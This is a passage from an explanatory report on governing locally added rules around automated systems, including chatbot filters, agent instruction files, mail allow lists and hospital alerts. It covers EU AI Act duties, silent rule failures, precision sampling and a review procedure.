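Claude Code checks prohibitions before approvals, so no saved approval can override an organisation's ban on a dangerous command. But this doesn't help with the database, because the command the agent runs is still called "npm run test". Companies can also check an agent's actions outside the agent. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes checks at the gateway between an agent and its tools, with a log of every evaluation. The gateway can stop a harmful request that passes through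 it, but not a command the agent runs directly on the developer's computer.

### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system or model and supply it under their own name, and deployers, who use a system in their work. A bank that builds a chatbot on a laboratory's model and offers the chatbot under its own name is usually the provider of the chatbot, while the laboratory remains the provider of the model. The bank can't pass responsibility for its filter settings to the laboratory just because the laboratory trained the model.

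Adding a filter or a system prompt shouldn't make the bank the provider of the model. The European Commission suggests in guidelines from July 2025 that a company that modifies a general-purpose model be treated as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing a blocklist involves no training. The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

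Local changes matter more in systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. Blocking one more word would rarely qualify, but adding a rule that rejects every applicant with an employment gap might, because it could change who gets a job and introduce a bias that the original provider never assessed.

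A company that only deploys a high-risk system still has duties under Article 26 of the EU AI Act. It has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. The log requirement doesn't oblige a company to record why an employee added a word to a blocklist. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so companies need to check the current date for their type of system.

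## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and how added rules can be governed

Most of the rules in the nine cases made sense when somebody wrote them. The table lists one rule, or kind of rule, from each case.

| Case | Who wrote it | Why it failed | Who noticed | How long it lasted | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin's date rule | A contributor | It treated 2010 as the far future | A volunteer, 14 months early | Less than a day to over 18 months | A corrected pattern |
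| Microsoft customers' allow lists | Mail administrators | Phishing became more dangerous | Microsoft | Often years | Microsoft ignored them for the worst messages |
| Reddit's AutoModerator rules | Volunteer moderators | People changed their wording, and authors left | Moderators who checked the queue | Until somebody edited the rule | Edits by hand |
| Wikipedia's edit filters | Trusted volunteers | Vandals moved on, or the pattern was too broad | Editors and filter managers | Varied | Managers narrowed filters or switched them off |
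| Meta's ban on "shaheed" | Meta | It ignored most of the word's meanings | Outside experts and the Oversight Board | At least four years | A test for signals of violence |
| ChatGPT's blocked names | OpenAI | They blocked true statements and namesakes | Users | Over a year for at least one name | Publicity, for one name |
| Claude Code's limit on comments | Anthropic | Newer models wrote better comments | Anthropic's staff | Until July 2026 | A rewritten prompt |
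| Coding agents' instruction files | Developers | The code moved and the text did not | Developers, seldom the agents | Months, if not fixed at once | A corrected line |
| Filters on companies' chatbots | The company's staff | The model or the business can change | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row describes a risk that follows from how these products work, since there is no recorded incident to put there.

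In most rows of the table, someone other than the rule's author noticed the fault. The table also over-represents faults that people can see, because someone whose mail disappears or whose chat ends has a reason to complain, and complaints reach bug trackers and newspapers. Nobody has the same reason to complain when a rule stops catching what it was written to catch.

### Rules that silently stop working

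The best evidence on silent failures comes from hospitals, where record systems alert doctors and nurses, for example when a patient is due for a test. Hospital staff write and maintain these alerts much as a company maintains its filters, although the alerts aren't built around a trained model and a person makes the final decision.

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated the number of missing or extra alerts from the usual daily numbers before and after each fault:

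| Alert | Fault | Duration | Estimated error | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on the heart drug amiodarone | Did not appear for new patients | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missed | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Did not appear | 850 days | 176,708 missed | From graphs, after it had resumed |
| All reminders, after a software upgrade | Appeared for the wrong patients | A few days | 859,182 extra | Users reported it immediately |
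| Drugs such as aspirin for heart patients | Appeared for patients already taking one | 19 days | 69,592 extra | Users reported it almost immediately |

One patient can set off the same alert many times, so these faults affected far fewer patients than the number of alerts. The wrong alerts were easier to notice than the missing ones. After the upgrade, the system recommended a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, an obvious error, while the two missing alerts went unnoticed for more than a year.

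The thyroid alert failed because somebody changed the system's internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099 and the rule still looked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. The alert applied only after a year of treatment, so the change had no visible effect for the first 12 months. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started.

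The lead alert failed because somebody had added two conditions, on the child's sex and smoking status, without specifying which values should match, so the conditions were never true. Wright and colleagues suspect that an employee opened the wrong rule. The hospital required staff to record every edit and its reason in a separate database, but that database had no entry for this rule since 2006. There was also an automatic log, but it was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained.

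They also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one such fault, and 19 had them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of faults from users' reports, while only 9 had found any through ongoing tests. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every fault before it reached users. The sample was small and people chose whether to answer, so the results don't describe American hospitals in general. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* later reported 68 cases from 14 sites across the United States, so the problem was not limited to one hospital.

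A filter around a language model could fail in the same way. If a bank blocks replies that contain its account numbers and then adopts a longer format, the filter may stop matching without an error message. Regular tests would reveal this if the bank wrote a new example each time. In Boston, a test with an old test patient would have passed because that patient would still have had the old drug code.

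A rule can also begin to stop the wrong things without any change to the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at the Mayo Clinic that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection. In April 2023 staff suddenly began to dismiss it much more often. The technical team found no error in its logic and no recent edit. The clinic had ended universal masking at about that time, which was one of several causes identified in interviews. The alert had started as a monitoring tool for infection specialists, and somebody had later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors. A panel of more than 30 experts who oversaw the clinic's alerts didn't know this.

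### Why it is easier to add a rule than to remove one

Adding a rule takes little work, and its author sees the benefit at once when the spam stops or the false accusation disappears. Removing a rule brings no visible benefit, and whoever removes it may be blamed if the old problem returns. The people a rule harms, such as a newcomer whose post vanishes or a supplier whose invoice never arrives, seldom know that a rule was responsible, and its author seldom hears from them.

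For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at the Boston hospital, including clinicians who receive alerts and committee members who approve them. Every month, a team reviewed alerts that clinicians almost never accepted, usually 1% of the time or less. The team took some of these alerts back to the committees that had approved them, but the committees were often reluctant to give them up. The hospital retired between zero and two alerts a month out of thousands. At two a month, retiring a tenth of 2,000 alerts would take more than eight years.

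One committee member said the balance was heavily towards "over alerting is better than under alerting". This caution is reasonable because a missing alert can harm a patient. But keeping useless alerts makes the useful ones less effective. Clinicians told Khan and Schnipper that they saw so many needless alerts that they had come to dismiss most alerts, including appropriate ones.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center made more progress by having people who received the alerts review them. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes how 24 volunteers, most of them trained to build parts of the record system, chose alerts to investigate and competed for small prizes. In two rounds of about three months each, they reviewed 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts, switching off 10, changing 42 and leaving 32 alone. Weekly alerts fell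 by about 71,000, or 15%. More than half of that reduction came from a single unnecessary alert, investigated by a primary care doctor who had not been trained to build the system. Because the volunteers chose which alerts to review, the other 335 may not have been as bad. McCoy and colleagues also counted only alerts and did not measure patients' health.

Rules are also harder to remove when nobody recorded why they were added. Chakrabarti found that only 0.9% of the lines in coding agents' instruction files record why somebody added them. Another study found some kind of reason for about a quarter, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as a reason. Developers rewrote files with recorded reasons 33% less often, but this may be because careful teams are more likely both to record reasons and to keep their files in order.

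### Differences that affect the remedy

When a rule most needs checking depends on whether it overrides the model or adjusts its score. Overrides, such as ChatGPT's blocked names, most need checking before they go live, because the model can't offset a mistake. Rules that add points most need it when the model changes, because the new model may distribute its scores differently. An override works the same way after such a change, but the system may no longer need it.

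The cases also differ in what outsiders can see. OpenAI's ban on goblins was public, while Copilot's word list was hidden. Publishing a rule lets outsiders find its faults, but it doesn't ensure that anyone looks for them. Most of the outdated instruction files that researchers found were public.

A platform's size affects both how well people can check its rules and how far a mistake spreads. The moderators of a small Reddit community can read every post their rules hold, and they know what their members mean by "for sale", but they may see too few cases to measure a rule's error rate. Meta has plenty of cases, but a single reviewer's mistake can spread across the whole platform, as it did with the Colombian cartoon. On a network with a billion posts a day, a rule that wrongly stopped one post in 100,000 would stop 10,000 harmless posts daily.

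### A rule that looks 88% right

Suppose a company's rule stops 400 messages a month. An employee reads a random sample of 100 and finds that 12 were harmless. The rule's estimated precision is 88%, which may seem good enough to keep it.

The best estimate from the sample is that 48 of the 400 messages were wrongly stopped. The 95% interval for the error rate is roughly 7% to 20%, or about 28 to 80 messages.

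A more important question is what would have happened without the rule. The company runs its model alone on the same 400 messages and finds that it would have stopped 340 of them. The other 60 are rule-only hits. The overall precision of 88% is compatible with very different results for these 60:

| Where the 48 errors lie | Correct stops the rule adds | Wrong stops the rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| All among the 340 that the model also stops | 60 | 0 |
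| Spread evenly over the 400 | About 53 | About 7 |
| All among the 60 rule-only hits | 12 | 48 |

In the last row, the rule adds 48 wrong stops and 12 correct ones. It could still be worth keeping if the 12 were attempts to steal passwords and the 48 were newsletters. If the 12 were ordinary advertisements and the 48 were customers' questions, the company should remove it.

The employee can check which of the 100 messages already sampled the model would have let through. About 15 should be such rule-only hits. If the sample's 12 errors were all among those 15, the interval for the error rate among rule-only hits would be about 55% to 93%, so more than half of what the rule adds would very probably be wrong. Reading all 60 rule-only hits would give the actual error rate for that month. A company that wants to know what a rule contributes should sample the rule-only hits separately, because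 a general sample contains too few of them.

It should also compare error rates between groups, which requires knowing how many harmless messages each group sent. Suppose 24 of the 48 errors affected customers who write in Spanish and 24 affected those who write in English. If the Spanish speakers sent 800 harmless messages and the English speakers sent 8,000, the rule wrongly stopped 3% of the Spanish speakers' harmless messages and 0.3% of the English speakers', even though the number of errors was the same. Estimating those totals requires sampling messages that the rule let through as well as those it stopped. The study of the C4 word list had no such sample for dialects.

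### A procedure for rules around a deployed model

In an invented example, a bank's chatbot falsely tells a customer that a fund offers a "guaranteed return". An employee adds a filter that blocks every reply containing those words. The filter also blocks a useful warning, "No fund can offer a guaranteed return."

Seven controls could govern this filter from its first day to its removal. The evidence for them varies:

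| Control | Case | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded owner and reason | Instruction files | Moderate: experiments, but on simple tasks |
| Log-only trial | Wikipedia's filters, hospital alerts | Limited: long use, no controlled comparison |
| Expiry or review date | Microsoft's allow entries | Limited: wide use, no published results |
| Appeals that reach the rule | Meta's stored cartoon | Strong on the fault, almost none on the remedy |
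| Limits that no local exception can cross | Microsoft's treatment of phishing | Limited: the company's own figures |
| Retesting at each model update | Claude's prompts, hospital alerts | Strong that updates cause faults, weak on how many a retest finds |
| Trial removal | Claude Code's prompt, Vanderbilt's alerts | Moderate: results before and after, but not for rare harm |

None of the organisations in these cases has tested all seven together.

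The record should name a job or team as the owner, because a named employee may leave. It should describe the incident and what would show that the filter is no longer needed, such as the chatbot answering 200 questions about the fund without promising a return. The software should save the author and date automatically and reject any rule without a reason. Boston's separate database depended on people remembering to fill it in, and it contained neither the edit that broke the lead alert nor the one that repaired it.

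Written reasons may become more important as language models take over maintaining prompts. In a further test by Chakrabarti, three models each maintained prompts for 64 tasks. Without notes, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, ended with 1.7 times as many instructions as the benchmark's own prompt, and the strongest, Opus 5, ended with 6.7 times as many. Notes shortened Opus 5's prompts more than those of the other two models. They also raised the share of requirements Opus 5 met by about 8 percentage points, but the margin of error was nearly as large and he ran the test only once.

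Next, the bank runs the filter in log-only mode. The Boston hospital does this with new alerts for a few weeks, sometimes up to a month. Within days the employee should see in the log the warnings that the filter would have blocked, and narrow the rule. If the false promise is too dangerous to leave unblocked, the filter can go live immediately with an end date a week or two away, and someone can read its matches until then. A sentence in the system prompt leaves no matches to read, so the bank would have to run saved questions with and without it.

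The filter then needs a review date. Practical 365's *Combination of Azure Automation, SharePoint Online, and Exchange Online* says the expiry of Microsoft's block entries has some merit because it makes administrators reconsider why a block exists. But a date doesn't guarantee a thorough review. Vanderbilt already reviewed each alert once or twice a year, and its volunteers still found reason to change or switch off 52 of the 84 they examined. The Mayo Clinic asked for a report within three months of a new alert's launch, but a report that early can't detect a change that comes years later. A reviewer should at least read the original reason for the filter, a sample of recent cases that only the rule flagged, and the test results.

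Customers also need a way to report a wrongly blocked reply, and the bank has to count successful reports against the filter. Otherwise an employee may answer each customer's question and leave the filter unchanged, much as Meta left the Colombian cartoon in its image bank. Meta's circuit breaker pauses such entries automatically. For a filter that prevents serious harm, an urgent review with a deadline is safer, because an attacker could file many appeals to try to get the filter paused. The Oversight Board asked Meta for such deadlines. Meta declined to set a single deadline for all its image banks because their uses differ too much, but promised to work towards a standard for each.

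Some protections should override local exceptions. The bank might decide that no team can let the chatbot reveal one customer's details to another, even through an allow list. Microsoft's *Secure by default* describes a similar limit on customers' exceptions for email. The bank should keep such limits few and, like Microsoft, provide a narrow route for legitimate exceptions. A central limit can go stale like any other added rule, and its mistakes are harder to escape because local staff can't get around it. It also needs an owner and a review date.

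The bank should rerun the tests for every rule whenever it changes the chatbot's model or the provider changes the classifier. Wright and colleagues recommend retesting hospital alerts after any rule change or major upgrade, and having someone other than the rule's author do the tests. In their survey, 18 of the 29 respondents named software upgrades as a cause of faults. The bank's tests should include false promises that the filter must block and warnings that it must allow. Running the new model without the filter would also show whether the model still makes false promises.

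If it doesn't, the bank can try removing the filter. McCoy and colleagues suggest trying a change on a small group or for a short time, watching for unexpected effects and reversing it if necessary. They remind hospitals that the existing arrangement isn't necessarily safe either. The easiest way for the bank to run such a trial is to put the filter back into log-only mode. If three months of matches contain only correct warnings, the bank can delete the filter and keep its test questions for the next model.

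An organisation with thousands of old rules can't do all this at once. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all dismissals, so reviewing the rules that trigger most often first can bring much of the benefit quickly. Users won't complain about rules that never match anything, so somebody has to test each of those with an example it should catch.

### Rare harms and expiry dates

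The most serious objection to expiry is that a rule may look useless because the harm it prevents is rare. If a filter stops one disaster every two years on average, at random times, the chance that it stops none is 94% over 45 days and still 61% over a year. Removing rules after a quiet period would almost always delete such a filter before it was needed. A log-only trial would be equally likely to record nothing.

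This is a strong argument against letting protective rules expire automatically, but a weaker one against letting exceptions expire. An expired exception usually causes an inconvenience, as with the missing DocuSign messages, because the normal checks resume, whereas an expired protection may leave nothing to stop the next disaster. Exceptions should lapse unless somebody renews them, while rules against severe harm should stay in force until somebody removes them. If the owner misses the review date, the reminder should go to a manager.

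Reviewers of such a rule can't rely on its record of matches. They need to test the system with and without the rule in invented dangerous situations, as with the safety rules in Claude Code's prompt. They should also count the problems the rule causes in the meantime. A filter that blocks one harmless reply a month needs much less justification than one that blocks a thousand.

### Whether publicity helps evaders

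Some rules, such as Wikipedia's filter against shouting, are easy to evade for anyone who has read them, and a fraudster would gain from knowing a bank's exact thresholds. None of the nine cases includes a measure of how much evasion results from publishing a rule, so it is hard to weigh that evasion against the mistakes that secrecy leaves uncorrected.

The objection also doesn't apply equally to every rule. A person whose name makes ChatGPT end a conversation is not trying to evade anything, and neither is a programmer who writes "gender" in a table of census data. When someone is trying to evade a rule, an organisation can hide the pattern and still publish the rule's purpose, the number of items it stops, its error rate and a way to appeal. It can also let a few trusted people outside the team read the pattern, as Wikipedia does with its edit filter helpers, but it needs enough of them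 to handle the complaints.

### Central review and local knowledge

People write their own rules partly because the central system is slow and doesn't know their circumstances, and a review procedure could bring both problems back. At the Boston hospital, it took months to compare a new policy with the alerts on contrast dye for scans. Staff described taking a proposal to a committee that met monthly and then being sent to another committee. Khan and Schnipper's interviews cover one hospital, but similar delays could easily happen in a bank whose safety team has to approve every blocked word. Employees might then put their rules where the team doesn't look, such as in a system prompt.

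Central reviewers can also know too little to judge a rule. At the Mayo Clinic, the expert panel could see that staff were dismissing the isolation alert, but the reason emerged from interviews that included clinicians at the site with the most dismissals. Vanderbilt's volunteers were local users who worked within the hospital's central process. They all followed the same steps and documented their work, so the central team generally approved their changes quickly.

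The amount of review should depend on what a rule can do. A team could start a log-only rule without permission, since it affects nobody. A colleague's approval may be enough for a rule that sends replies to a human reviewer. Someone outside the team should check an override that blocks replies for every customer, or an exception to a safety filter. The central team would set a few fixed limits, run the tests after each model update, and look for rules with missing owners or unusual error rates. It would leave the wording of rules to people who know what their customers mean, and ask them to show the results.
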